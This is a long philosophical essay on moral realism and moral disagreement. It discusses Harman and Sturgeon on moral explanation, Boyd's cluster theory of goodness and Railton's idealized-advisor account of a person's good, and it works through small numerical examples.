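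Stich has argued that the method would not help much, because people who start from their own culture's norms and only remove inconsistencies will end up with tidier versions of those norms. Fitzpatrick has several answers. Realists usually want beliefs to explain and support one another as well as to be consistent, and few people's inherited moral views would pass that test unchanged. Facts that seem unrelated to a dispute may also matter. The philosopher Norman Daniels suggested, for example, that utilitarians and followers of John Rawls disagree about justice partly because they rely on different theories of what a person is. And some advocates of the method want people to seek out experiences that might change their minds, such as reading novels or meeting people who disagree with them.

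Fitzpatrick doesn't think these answers show that people would converge. He thinks nobody has described reflective equilibrium precisely enough to say where it would lead.

His argument also weakens evidence from agreement. If two cultures both condemn unprovoked assault, they may have inherited the same norm or share an innate tendency to learn it, and they may not have thought much about whether it is correct. Their agreement would then be no better evidence than the agreement between the laboratories with the same faulty counter.

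### Whether reflection and information change moral judgments

Reflection sometimes changes moral judgments, but much of the reflection people actually do falls well short of reflective equilibrium. In psychological studies that Fitzpatrick cites, people who condemned consensual incest between siblings often could not explain why it was wrong. They looked for reasons to support their judgment and kept it even when they ran out of reasons. Other studies have found that people can revise a first reaction to fit a principle they hold.

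To find out how much of a moral dispute depends on facts, researchers would need to measure moral and factual beliefs separately, give people information, and measure both again. Suppose 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of another support the death penalty, and the groups also disagree about whether it deters murder. If good evidence brought them to agree about deterrence and the gap in support fell from 30 points to 20, their disagreement about deterrence would account for about a third of the gap. The other 20 points might come from different values, but also from other factual disagreements or from people not having thought through what they had learned. The study of the framed man measured both kinds of belief, but only once, and it gave nobody new evidence.

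### Philosophers as a test case

Leiter thinks disagreement among philosophers is the clearest challenge to realism, because philosophers come closer than anyone else to ideal conditions for moral inquiry. They know each other's arguments and have spent years thinking about them. Yet utilitarians and Kantians still disagree about what makes an act right, and egalitarians and libertarians still disagree about what justice requires.

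Surveys can measure how divided philosophers are. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 philosophical questions. They could track how views had changed because they had surveyed 931 philosophers on 30 questions in 2009, as described in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). But a survey cannot show whether the philosophers on each side have reasoned equally well.

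Philosophers differ from idealized agents in several other ways. An expert on Kant may know the arguments about punishment well but know little about whether prison reduces crime. Philosophers also learn from one another, so their judgments are not independent. Fitzpatrick sees little reason to think that philosophers are much less prone to bias than other people. Parfit hoped that philosophers would eventually converge, since people have studied ethics without religious constraints for only a short time. Disagreement about theories can also make philosophers seem to disagree more about particular acts than they do. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian can both condemn slavery for different reasons.

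The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that philosophers have not settled which influences on a moral judgment count as shortcomings, and suggests that any confident estimate of how much disagreement would survive ideal conditions may be premature. Emotion is one of its examples. If a southerner's anger at an insult distorts his judgment, idealization should remove the anger, and his approval of retaliation might go with it. If anger sometimes helps people recognize that someone has wronged them, an idealized southerner might keep both the anger and the approval. Research on actual southerners could show how many approve of retaliation and what they believe about its effects, but not which idealization is right.

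## Boyd and Sturgeon on goodness as a natural property

A realist who does not expect idealized agents to agree needs some other reason to believe in moral facts. Nicholas Sturgeon's reason was that moral facts help to explain what happens. In *Moral Explanations*, a paper from the mid-1980s, he proposed testing whether a moral fact is relevant to explaining an event by asking whether the event would still have happened if the moral fact had been different. In his best-known example, Sturgeon thinks that Hitler would never have ordered the Holocaust if he had not been morally depraved, so his depravity helps explain why he did. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009), Sturgeon also argued that the American anti-slavery movement would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad.

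A moral fact can have effects like these without everyone accepting it. Slavery was bad enough to turn many people against it, but many slaveholders kept defending it. If its badness helped cause the movement against it, its badness was real whether or not the two sides would ever have agreed.

### Harman's challenge

Sturgeon was replying to Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977), which compares two people who each make a judgment without stopping to reason. A physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks a proton has gone by. Someone else rounds a corner, sees children pour gasoline on a cat and light it, and thinks this is wrong. The physicist's judgment is evidence of a proton, because the best explanation of why she made it is that a proton caused the trail. To explain the other judgment, we have to assume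 that the children are burning a cat and that the observer has a certain moral sensibility, perhaps from upbringing. Harman thinks we do not also have to assume that burning the cat is wrong.

Harman considers the possibility that the children are burning the cat *because* it is wrong, so that its wrongness would explain their action. He answers that their belief that it is wrong would explain their action, whether or not the belief is true. He also denies that ethics gets the indirect support that mathematics gets from physics. Nobody can see the number 12, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they do see, and he finds no similar use for moral principles.

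Harvard University's *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. A non-moral fact is evidence for a moral fact only if it entails the moral fact or the moral fact is part of its best explanation.
2. Moral facts never figure in the best explanation of anything non-moral.
3. No non-moral fact entails a moral fact.
4. So we cannot have evidence for any moral fact.
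5. So there are no moral facts.

Sturgeon noticed that premise 2 has to cover all non-moral facts, not only people's moral judgments. If Hitler's depravity helps to explain his orders, premise 2 is false, whatever explains our opinion of him. The step from 4 to 5 is also doubtful, since there could be facts for which nobody has evidence. Harman did not accept the nihilist conclusion. He thought moral facts could explain things if they were identical to suitable non-moral facts. Sturgeon wanted to show that moral facts can explain things even if nobody can define them in non-moral terms.

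Sturgeon also applies his test to the cat. If the children had not been doing anything wrong, they would not have been burning a cat. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) gives the example that they might have been petting it, in which case the observer would not have condemned them. But a person who hates children and assumes that any child having fun is misbehaving would have condemned them anyway. The wrongness of the act therefore explains the first observer's judgment but not this person's, although both judgments are true.

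Harman may instead have had in mind a case where the children burn the cat exactly as they did, but burning cats is not wrong. The observer would presumably still condemn them. Sturgeon grants this, but he points out that the same is true of the physicist. If her theory were badly mistaken and vapor trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still have thought that she saw a proton.

This reply puts ethics on a par with physics only if our basic moral assumptions are about as secure as our physical theories. Sturgeon assumes that only a depraved person would order the murder of millions, and hardly anyone disputes that. But many moral disputes are about assumptions of this kind. Someone who thinks animal suffering does not matter will agree that the children burned the cat but deny that there was any wrongness to explain the observer's reaction. Sturgeon shows that people who already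 accept some moral facts can use them in explanations, but this gives a skeptic less reason to accept any.

### Whether the underlying facts do all the explaining

Hitler was racist, paranoid and self-aggrandizing, and these traits seem enough to explain his orders. According to the Pomona notes, Sturgeon expected Harman to answer that Hitler acted as he did because of what he wanted. If a full description of his psychology explains everything he did, then calling him depraved seems to add a moral judgment but not another cause.

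An example from another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes shows what is wrong with this inference. A pigeon pecks at a crimson dot. The crimson color was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it does not follow that the dot's redness was irrelevant. If the pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, it would have pecked at a scarlet dot too, and "because it was red" is the more informative explanation. Similarly, people with different fears and ambitions might have given Hitler's orders, and a description of his psychology does not identify what they would have had in common with him.

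Oliveira and Perrine, in *Cornell Realism, Explanation, and Natural Properties*, describe how the Cornell realists develop this reply by comparing depravity to pain. Many different physical states can amount to being in pain. Someone who knew only about those states would have no reason to group them together, and so could not use past cases of pain to predict that an injured runner will stop. In the same way, knowing that a woman is depraved helps us predict what she will do in a situation she has never faced.

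Harman objected in 1986 that the realist must explain *why* our beliefs or Hitler's actions vary with the moral facts, not just show that they do. Sturgeon answered that moral facts get their causal powers from the natural facts they depend on, much as a pain can make someone stop running because of the physical state that underlies it.

Sturgeon's reply works well for depravity and cruelty, since these words already describe a person's psychology, but it is harder to apply to wrongness. A forged check and a broken promise may both be wrong, but knowing this does little to help us predict what either will lead to. Oliveira and Perrine cite a 2008 paper in which Michael Rubin raises a similar doubt about whether goodness, as Boyd understands it, helps us predict anything. To answer this doubt, a realist has to show that good things have something in common besides our approval of them.

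Even if moral explanations survive these objections, they may not establish realism. Sinclair argues that expressivists, who are non-cognitivists, can also accept that Hitler ordered the Holocaust because he was depraved. He treats such claims as "programme explanations", which explain an event by citing a property that ensures some suitable cause is present, even if the property is not itself that cause. If he is right, moral explanations do not favour realism over expressivism, because both sides can use them.

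### Boyd's account of goodness

Boyd tries to say what good things have in common, starting from the way biologists classify animals. Members of a species usually share many features of body and behavior, but a particular animal may lack some of them and still belong to the species. The features tend to occur together because of processes such as interbreeding. Boyd calls such a kind a homeostatic property cluster, after the processes by which a body keeps its temperature steady. Health is another of his examples. No list of conditions is necessary and sufficient for being healthy, but the properties of healthy people tend to support one another.

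Boyd thinks moral goodness is a cluster too, and he starts from human needs. Some are physical or medical. Others are psychological or social, and he suggests these include love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art, intellectual life and physical recreation. He does not claim this list is complete. What people need is an empirical question, and may be a hard one.

Human goods are the things that satisfy these needs. Boyd thinks they tend to support one another when people have them in moderation. Good health makes it easier to see friends, for example, and friends help a sick person recover. Boyd thinks this holds across a society as well as within one life, so meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's. He therefore denies that his theory is a form of egoism.

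Goods do not automatically support one another. Boyd thinks various psychological and social mechanisms help them do so, probably including mutual respect, political democracy, egalitarian social relations, customs of courtesy and ready access to education. In a factory whose employers despise their workers, for instance, more production may bring the workers worse health and less control over their lives. The same factory might improve all three if employers and workers respected each other.

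On this theory, moral goodness is the cluster of human goods together with the mechanisms that unify it. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it helps people obtain these goods or strengthens the mechanisms. Education can be good in both ways, since people need intellectual life and educated people may be better at running a democracy, which is one of the mechanisms.

Boyd compares moral practice to designing a car. Economy, performance and comfort conflict if an engineer pursues any one too far, but balancing them is part of what makes a design good, and a technical advance may improve all three at once. Similarly, Boyd does not think a government should pursue health regardless of the effect on other goods, because doing so could damage the mechanisms that keep health and the other goods together.

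Goodness in this sense depends on what human beings are like, but not on anyone's opinion of it. If people need friendship, a society that despises friendship is mistaken about what is good for its members. Boyd accepts that a nonhuman mind could understand what is good for people and not care about it.

Boyd calls his theory "homeostatic consequentialism" because it judges actions by their consequences. This makes it controversial as a moral theory, since a Kantian may say that framing an innocent man is wrong even if it would protect the whole cluster of goods. Boyd offers his theory as a worked example to show that moral realism is defensible, without claiming to have refuted such views. He expects that philosophers could defend realism in a similar way starting from other plausible moral theories. But if every plausible moral theory can be combined with realism, someone convinced of realism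 still has to find out which of them is true.

### Learning what is good

Boyd replies to Harman that observation has the same role in ethics as in science. If goodness is a natural property of the kind that psychologists and historians study, people can learn about it by watching how others live, sympathizing with them and noticing their own reactions. He thinks some early beliefs about human needs were bound to be roughly right, since evolution would hardly have left people unable to recognize what they and others need. Most later inquirers held false beliefs about God's role in morality, but they could still start from these early beliefs and correct them, just as biologists before Darwin learned a great deal about anatomy while believing that God had designed every animal.

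According to Boyd, the most important experiments for ethics are political and social ones that nobody set up for the purpose. People could not have discovered how much they need art until some of them had the leisure to make and enjoy it. People learned from early democracies how democracy affects other human goods, and Boyd thinks this equipped them to see how deeply wrong slavery was. Writing in the 1980s, he thought socialist societies were only beginning to provide the data needed to judge egalitarian practices.

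Oliveira and Perrine doubt that people learn about ethics from experience in the way Boyd describes. They argue that opposition to slavery and the civil rights movements owed nothing substantial to scientific discoveries, and that nobody can say which experiment would test Rawls's theory of justice. Boyd has a reasonable answer about slavery, because the experiments he has in mind took place in parliaments and workplaces rather than laboratories.

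The results of political experiments are harder to interpret, though. Suppose two observers agree that a revolution gave people more equal incomes and less control over their own lives. The one who cares more about equality calls it a success, while the one who cares more about control calls it a failure. Both can learn from the revolution which goods occur together and whether its effects were stable, but it is less clear how they could learn from it how much each good counts.

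### Why people disagree

Boyd accepts that some moral disputes are very hard to settle. One of his explanations is that ethics resembles the politically controversial social sciences, in which the subject is complex, the evidence is messy and powerful people have an interest in the result. The doctrine of the divine right of kings, for example, served kings and aristocrats, and Boyd thinks class interests have similarly distorted much psychological research on intelligence. Where such interests are strong, he would expect disagreement to last even if the question has a definite answer.

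Separate traditions can also reach very different moral views, because they may have started with beliefs that were right about different things, had their thinking distorted in different ways and gone through different social experiments. One society might have long experience of large families whose members look after one another, and another of people choosing their own work and spouses. Each would have learned something about human needs that the other has missed. Boyd thinks two such traditions could reach conclusions so different that none of the methods they currently share would resolve the dispute. The dispute may still have an objective answer, provided that the same human goods guide how both traditions use the word "good". One tradition might eventually discover that answer on its own, or people might discover it by combining what both have learned.

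This case shows how moral facts can exist without present agreement or any present means of reaching it, but not that idealized agents would disagree. Fully informed members of the two societies would know everything both had learned, and class interests would not distort their judgment. Boyd's explanations apply mainly to actual people and leave open whether people who knew all the facts would still disagree.

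Many people would draw the relativist conclusion from such cases that each tradition is right relative to its own standards. The two traditions would then differ without contradicting each other, much as milk can be good for Tad and bad for Lonnie. Sturgeon (1994), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism*, observes that sympathetic discussions of relativism have concentrated on the simpler case of one culturally uniform society considering the values of another. Equally systematic differences occur within a single society influenced by several cultures.

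Sturgeon rejects relativism partly because he is more optimistic than many philosophers about how many moral disagreements can be settled. But he thinks relativism would be a puzzling response even if many could not be settled, and a troubling one in practice when people who disagree deal with each other regularly. Suppose two doctors from different traditions share a patient who is dying. One thinks they should tell her, and the other thinks they should tell only her family. If each is right relative to a different tradition, their views do not contradict each other, but the doctors still have to decide what to tell her.

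### How much disagreement Boyd expects

Boyd's theory permits lasting disagreement but does not predict much of it, because he expects that almost all ordinary moral disputes would end if people agreed on non-moral matters such as human nature, how economies work and whether any gods exist. He holds that even disputes between general moral theories come mostly from disagreements about these non-moral matters.

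Boyd uses the term "rational supervenience" for a relation between opinions, in which the accepted standards of moral argument settle nearly all of people's moral opinions about actual cases once their non-moral opinions are settled. Ordinary supervenience, which Brink describes, is a relation between moral and non-moral facts. It could hold without rational supervenience if moral facts depended on natural facts in a way that people could not work out.

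He needs this claim to answer an objection based on the realist's own standards of evidence. A realist has to rely on some moral theory to explain why people make moral mistakes. But when a field contains many plausible rival theories, a careful inquirer should be less confident in any one of them. Boyd replies that the plausible rivals largely agree about which judgments were mistakes and what caused them. A utilitarian and a Kantian, for example, can both attribute the defense of slavery to the slaveholders' interests and their false beliefs about the people they enslaved. A realist can then rely on this shared explanation without first choosing between the theories.

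The studies of cultural differences give this prediction mixed support. The dispute over honor may rest partly on factual beliefs about reputation, as Boyd would expect. But the American and Chinese students disagreed about the framed man even though they gave similar answers about the suffering involved. This is weak evidence against Boyd, because neither group was fully informed.

Boyd also treats rational supervenience as strong evidence for moral realism, but this argument is less convincing. People have similar needs, and so may come to approve of similar things whether or not there are moral facts. An expressivist could therefore expect the same agreement.

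### Two fully informed theorists

Boyd observes that philosophers with very different moral theories tend to agree about actual cases and disagree about imaginary ones. In one of Harman's examples, a doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one for his organs. Philosophers who argue about this case usually stipulate that nobody will find out. In a real hospital, a policy of taking organs this way would soon make people afraid to come in for tests, which would damage health as well as trust and safety. Theories that put different weights on these goods can all condemn the policy.

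Boyd does not use numbers, but a small calculation shows how this works. Anna and Ben are fully informed theorists who both value health, friendship and autonomy, meaning control over one's own life. Anna weights them at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Ben at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They agree about what each policy would do, and they score its effect on each good out of ten. Anna multiplies each score by her weight for that good and adds the results, so a strict quarantine that scores 9, 5 and 2 gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.4.

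| Policy | Health | Friendship | Autonomy | Anna's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a free clinic | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Open no clinic | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Strict quarantine | 9 | 5 | 2 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| No quarantine | 2 | 5 | 9 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

Anna and Ben both prefer the clinic. People who are well can see their friends and run their own lives, so the three goods rise together, and the clinic scores higher on all three. Anyone who gives each good some positive weight will therefore prefer it. Anna and Ben can still agree when the goods move together imperfectly. If going without the clinic scored 8 on autonomy instead of 4, Anna would still prefer the clinic by 1.6 points and Ben by 0.4.

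The quarantine improves health but reduces autonomy. Friendship scores the same with or without it, since quarantine and illness both keep friends apart. If *h* is the weight a person gives to health and *a* the weight they give to autonomy, the quarantine scores 7*h* − 7*a* more than no quarantine. A person will therefore want the quarantine if they give more weight to health and oppose it if they give more weight to autonomy. More information about the quarantine's effects will not resolve Anna and Ben's disagreement, because they already agree about those effects.

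Boyd may say that it is indeterminate which of these two policies is better. On his theory, facts about the human goods and the mechanisms that unify them give the goods their relative importance. Those facts may rule out some weightings, such as one that gives health no weight, without singling out one exact set of weights. If they allow both Anna's weights and Ben's, nothing makes either ranking the correct one. The clinic is definitely better than no clinic, because every permitted weighting ranks it higher.

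However, Boyd would not have to call the quarantine case indeterminate, because the scores leave out how each policy would affect the mechanisms that hold the goods together. A strict quarantine could be definitely worse if it would destroy people's trust in their doctors and government for a generation. Boyd thinks theory and evidence can sometimes settle how much the different parts of a cluster matter.

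If the case is indeterminate, Anna and Ben should stop disagreeing once they understand this, because Anna would have no grounds for saying that the quarantine is definitely better, nor Ben for saying that it is definitely worse. Boyd remarks that philosophers who predict moral agreement probably do not mean agreement that a question has no determinate answer. But his theory would lead us to expect this agreement from people who knew everything, including what goodness is. If Anna and Ben know only the non-moral facts, and each thinks their own weights are correct, they could argue forever.

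### What indeterminacy concedes

Biologists' experience with species supports Boyd's claim that indeterminacy is compatible with realism. When one species gradually gives rise to another, some populations in between do not clearly belong to either, yet biologists do not conclude that species are unreal. A sharper definition would hide the gradual variation on which evolution depends, so Boyd thinks that a realist about species should *expect* unclear cases. If goodness is a similar kind of cluster, we should also expect some moral questions to have no answer.

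Boyd makes the same point about health. Researchers comparing two treatments might have to decide which of two patients is healthier when medical theory does not settle it. Boyd says they would try to decide in a way that did not favor either treatment. They would be adopting a convention for the study. Nobody would think they had discovered which patient was really healthier, even though some people are plainly healthier than others.

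This defense preserves realism about the clinic, but if the quarantine case is indeterminate, Boyd agrees with the anti-realist that no fact makes one policy better than the other. Anti-realists have always relied on stubborn disputes of this sort, and Boyd accepts their conclusion about these disputes while denying that it extends to the rest of morality. How much he concedes depends on how often the goods conflict, which he thinks happens in a few real cases and in many of the ones philosophers invent.

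Indeterminacy is also more awkward in ethics than in biology. When a population does not clearly belong to a species, Boyd recommends describing in detail how it resembles typical members and how it differs from them, and a biologist can stop there. But a government in an epidemic has to impose the quarantine or not, and a precise description of how each choice would affect health and autonomy does not settle which to choose.

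Boyd's advice to look for better designs can help in some of these cases. Suppose the government could set up a testing program that scored 7, 6 and 7. Anna and Ben would both give it 6.7, which is higher than either gives the quarantine or doing nothing. They would agree about what to do without agreeing about how much health and autonomy matter. If no such program were available, the government would have to choose on some other basis, such as a vote.

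Another worry is that a realist could call any dispute indeterminate once it proved hard to settle. Boyd guards against this by insisting that many hard questions have answers that people have not yet found. But he then needs a way to tell whether a lasting dispute is indeterminate or just unresolved. His theory suggests looking at the mechanisms by which the goods support one another. If further facts about these mechanisms would favor one side, the question has an answer. If all such facts were in and still favored neither side, it would be reasonable to call the question indeterminate. Nobody can yet apply this test to a large moral controversy, so an anti-realist can fairly ask why Boyd expects most such controversies to have answers.

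Boyd acknowledges that his defense of realism depends on optimistic empirical claims about human nature, in particular about how well human goods fit together. He accepts that moral realism as people ordinarily understand it would be false if these goods could be combined only in two or more stable ways, each of which sacrificed some goods to others.

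## Railton on what is good for a person

While Boyd asks what human beings in general need, Railton asks in the third part of his 1986 paper what is good for a particular person, and he allows that the answer may differ from person to person. He calls this "non-moral" good because something can be good for a person without being morally good, as a thief's escape may be good for the thief. Even a complete moral skeptic can accept that some things are good for people in this sense, so Railton starts here and turns to right and wrong afterwards.

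### From wants to objective interests

Railton rejects the simplest theory, that whatever people want is good for them, because people's wants often come from ignorance or confusion, as they discover later. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates the same problem with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. If she married him, she would get what she wants and be unhappy.

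Railton calls a person's wants their "subjective interests" and compares them to tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of facts about the sugar, the person and the surroundings. Railton calls these facts the "reduction basis" of the sweetness. A want has a reduction basis too. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveler, craves milk because he is homesick and milk is familiar. Although these facts are objective and explain why Lonnie wants milk, they give him no reason to think it would do him good.

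Railton therefore turns to an idealized version of the person. He calls the actual person A and the idealized one A+, so Lonnie's A+ is Lonnie-Plus. A+'s knowledge is complete and vivid, and he makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ found himself in A's actual condition. The facts about A and his circumstances that lead A+ to his answer are the reduction basis of that answer, and they give A an objective interest. Something is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one of A's objective interests.

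A+ also ranks A's options from better to worse. Something can be *a* good for A because it has some merit, even if it is not *the* good for A once A+ has weighed everything. The comfort of a familiar taste may be *a* good for Lonnie. Railton also distinguishes what is good for a person in itself from what is good only as a means. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because they will restore his health, while health may be good for him in itself.

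### Why A+ does not choose for himself

What A+ wants for himself may differ from what is good for A, because the two have different needs. A may badly need more information, for example, while A+ does not want any because he already has all of it. In a 2013 article on the online forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to see a movie. It would be good for this person to look up the session times, but their fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look.

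A+ is therefore better understood as an advisor. Rosati (1995) calls such a figure an "Ideal Advisor" in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*. The advice has to suit A as he is, with his present tastes and limited knowledge. If Lonnie would find a remedy too disgusting to swallow, Lonnie-Plus has to take that into account, even if he would drink it himself without complaint.

Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside when he imagines being A. He treats this as a measurement problem. Asking people what they prefer can change their preferences, and giving them complete information would presumably change those preferences much more. Railton concludes that his theory needs a "perturbation theory", meaning an account of how idealization disturbs the interests it is supposed to reveal. This framing assumes that A's interests exist before idealization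 and that A+ can misreport them.

### The facts behind the verdict

Besides knowing that Lonnie is dehydrated, Lonnie-Plus knows that clear liquids would help with his homesickness too, how little Lonnie would enjoy them, whether he could get used to them, and what the local shops sell. According to Railton, these facts together make clear liquids good for Lonnie, and would do so even if nobody had ever thought of Lonnie-Plus.

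Lonnie's objective interest explains why Lonnie-Plus would choose clear liquids for him. That choice is a sign of what is good for Lonnie and does not create it. Railton makes this point through a comparison with uranium, where the physics explains the informed person's confidence and not the other way round.

Other theories that use idealized agents reverse this order. *On the limits of idealized values* defines "idealizing subjectivism" as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, *and because*, the agent would have certain attitudes toward it after some idealization. Railton can accept the "if and only if" for what is good for a person, but he rejects the "because".

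The comparison with uranium is imperfect because physicists can measure decay with a counter, without asking what an ideal physicist would believe. Railton, however, identifies the relevant facts about Lonnie as the ones that would lead Lonnie-Plus to his verdict. Lonnie's shoe size, for example, plays no part in his interest in clear liquids because Lonnie-Plus would not care about it. A critic can say that the verdict still determines which facts count.

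Railton's best answer is that facts about Lonnie also determine what would move Lonnie-Plus. The reduction basis includes Lonnie's dispositions, and he is already disposed to want clear liquids if he understood his condition, just as a dry sugar cube is already soluble. This is true whether or not anyone reaches a verdict about it. But on this answer, a person's good depends on their psychology in a way that the decay of uranium does not depend on anyone's. Someone with Lonnie's body but a settled indifference to his own health might have different interests.

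### How people learn what is good for them

Railton wants objective interests to meet two conditions that he thinks any realist about value must satisfy. The first, which he calls independence, is that the interests exist whether or not anyone believes in them or has good reason to. The second, feedback, is that people's interactions with their interests shape what they think and do.

Railton illustrates feedback by continuing Lonnie's story. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Still craving something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up and buys two bottles, one after the other. He drinks more that night and feels much better in the morning. He never works out that he was dehydrated, but when he falls ill on later trips he tends to look for 7-Up or something like it. Eventually he wants clear liquids whenever he feels this way and dislikes the idea of milk. Railton calls this process the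 "wants/interests mechanism".

Objective interests also explain why Tad, who wanted clear liquids from the start, recovers sooner than Lonnie. Tad does better because his wants match his interests, whether he knows the standard treatment or is just lucky. Believing that they match is not enough, since Lonnie could be certain that he needed milk and still feel worse after drinking it.

The mechanism is most plausible for basic needs. Humans could hardly have survived without tending to want the food that keeps them alive. Railton thinks it can also work for interests that come from a person's talents or position. For instance, a worker who becomes a manager may find himself less inclined to respond to employees' grievances than he used to think managers should be. But Railton claims only a "breezy plausibility" for the general argument and accepts that the mechanism is unreliable. Many people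 never recognize some of their most important interests, and a culture can teach its members to want things that are bad for them.

Railton's remarks about sugar show that shared wants can be misleading. Once factories could produce refined sugar on a large scale, people with very different traditional diets began eating a great deal of it, and consumption kept rising even in societies that knew it was unhealthy. Any explanation of this has to include how human bodies respond to sugar and how producers came to supply it, so the widespread desire for sugar is poor evidence that eating so much of it is good for people.

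Railton predicts some agreement about what is desirable. He expects more of it where people are most alike, as in their basic motives, and where they can learn by trial and error without special knowledge, though he does not claim to have confirmed this. If he is right, agreement among idealized selves about health or friendship would come from similarities among the people who were idealized. It would be good evidence about what benefits people like them, but it would not show that the same things would benefit someone unlike them.

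### Different lives for different people

One of Railton's examples is an undergraduate who thinks he is cut out to be a mathematician. After taking courses in mathematics and philosophy, he comes to prefer a career in philosophy, which suits his abilities and attitudes better. Suppose his roommate really is suited to mathematics. The student's idealized self recommends philosophy and the roommate's recommends mathematics, and both can be right, as Lonnie-Plus and Tad-Plus were about their different drinks.

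They would contradict each other only if one claimed that philosophy was better for the student and the other denied it. Before he took the courses, the student himself would have denied it and been wrong, so his good is relational but not relative to his opinion.

On Railton's theory, then, we should expect idealized selves to recommend many different lives, and these differences are not disagreements about value. People can still disagree about value, though. Someone who thinks that only a life of religious devotion is good for anyone could know everything about the student, including what his idealized self would recommend, and still insist that philosophy would be bad for him. Full information about the student does not include the claim that Railton's theory of a person's good is correct. Fully informed people who accepted the theory should agree about the student, but the theory does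 not guarantee that fully informed people would accept it.

Railton accepts that cruelty can be good for a person who would remain cruel under full information. Suppose a man enjoys humiliating people and, after learning in vivid detail what his victims suffer, would still want himself to go on doing it. On Railton's theory, humiliating people is good for him. Railton thinks we can explain our objection by saying that the humiliation is morally bad, much as we can say that a philistine's pleasures lack aesthetic value. He prefers this to insisting that cruelty could never be part of anyone's good, which he suspects is wishful thinking.

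This position is reasonable, though many people will find it hard to accept. It lets the man's victims agree with him about what benefits him and still condemn him. It also means that Railton cannot define a right action as one that the agent's own idealized self would recommend. His account of moral rightness gives weight to everyone's interests.

### When the order of learning matters

All of this assumes that there is a definite answer to what A+ would want, which Railton discusses in a long footnote. Ties don't worry him, because if A+ finds several lives equally appealing, then those lives are equally good for A. The more serious possibility is that the description of A+ is not specific enough to determine what he would want at all.

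Railton's first response begins with small changes of belief. People can often say with some confidence how one new fact would change what a person wants. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, for example, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Someone could in principle get from A to A+ through a long series of such changes, each with a predictable effect. But this gives a single answer only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which Railton calls "a big 'if'".

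A numerical example shows what could go wrong. Nora has to choose between staying in her village and taking a job in the city. Her desire to take the job has a strength of 9, and her desire to stay has a strength of 3. She doesn't know that her closest friend is about to move back to the village, and learning this would add 2 to her desire to stay. She also doesn't know that her grandparents made great sacrifices to keep the family house, and learning this would double her desire to stay, whatever its strength at the time.

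If Nora learns about her friend first, her wish to stay rises to (3 + 2) × 2 = 10, and she prefers the village. If she learns about her grandparents first, it rises to 3 × 2 + 2 = 8, and she prefers the city. Either way she ends up with the same information about her choice and has made no error of reasoning. Order would never matter if swapping any two facts left the result unchanged, but people do not seem to be like that, because a first impression often affects how they take in what they learn next.

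Railton's second response is that beliefs and desires tend to vary together. People who want very different careers or ways of life usually have different beliefs too, and their desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. If the description of A+ fixed all of his beliefs, it might therefore fix most of his desires. Railton calls this another "big if", and Nora's case is the kind in which it would fail. She might realize that the order affected her and try to correct for it, but she would not learn from this whether to correct toward 8 or toward 10.

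The damage is limited because the order matters only when the choice is close. In either order, Nora would have stayed if she had wanted the job with a strength of 6 and left if she had wanted it with a strength of 12. A realist can say that the village is definitely better for her if every reasonable order leads to that verdict, and that the matter is indeterminate if reasonable orders lead to different verdicts. Clear liquids would presumably still be good for Lonnie, since it is hard to think of an order that would end with Lonnie-Plus recommending milk.

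The order of information also matters when we compare different people's idealized selves. If that order can change what Nora's idealized self recommends, then Nora-Plus and her sister's idealized self might want the same thing for the family only because both heard about the grandparents last.

J. David Velleman raises a related objection to Richard Brandt, whose work on rational desire influenced Railton. Brandt defines the good in terms of what a person would desire after repeatedly and vividly representing the relevant facts to themselves. Velleman objects that the same facts can be vividly represented in different ways. A patient might read the survival statistics for an operation, watch a film of it or listen to someone who has had it, and each could affect the patient's desires differently. None of these is obviously the correct way to present the facts. Railton can reply that A+ would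 consider all of them, but A+ would then have to consider them in some order and decide how much weight to give each. As with Nora, the safest reply is that a person's good is determinate where all reasonable presentations would lead to the same verdict.

### One advisor for many lives

In 1994, Sobel published four objections to theories of this kind, which crazy88 summarizes to ask whether they also threaten proposals for extrapolating people's wishes. One objection is that a person's outlook changes over time. An idealized self based on Nora at 20 might advise her not to have children, while one based on Nora at 50 might advise the opposite. Listening to only one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one against the other.

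Railton partly avoids this by saying that something is good for A *at a time* if the facts that give A the interest exist at that time. This gives one answer for Nora at 20 and another for Nora at 50. But a decision about children affects her at both ages, and Railton sets aside the question of changing interests.

crazy88 and the co-author suggest a kind of parliament, based on an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Versions of Nora extrapolated from different times and along different paths would vote on her options and make trades with one another. This might be a sensible way to reach a decision, but the result could depend on how many seats each version had. The article proposes the parliament as a way of finding out roughly what a person values, and concedes that it may not work as a theory of what makes something valuable. A realist needs the second kind of theory.

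Two more of Sobel's objections concern experience. He argues that nobody can properly judge some lives without living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. A soldier who had fought in a war might be unable to experience a quiet life as someone who had never left home would. Sobel thinks the most plausible solution is for the idealized self to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But he objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it, so the idealized self might still misjudge it. The process might also drive the idealized self insane. Stipulating that it remains sane may not help, because anyone who could stay sane might be too different from the original person to advise them.

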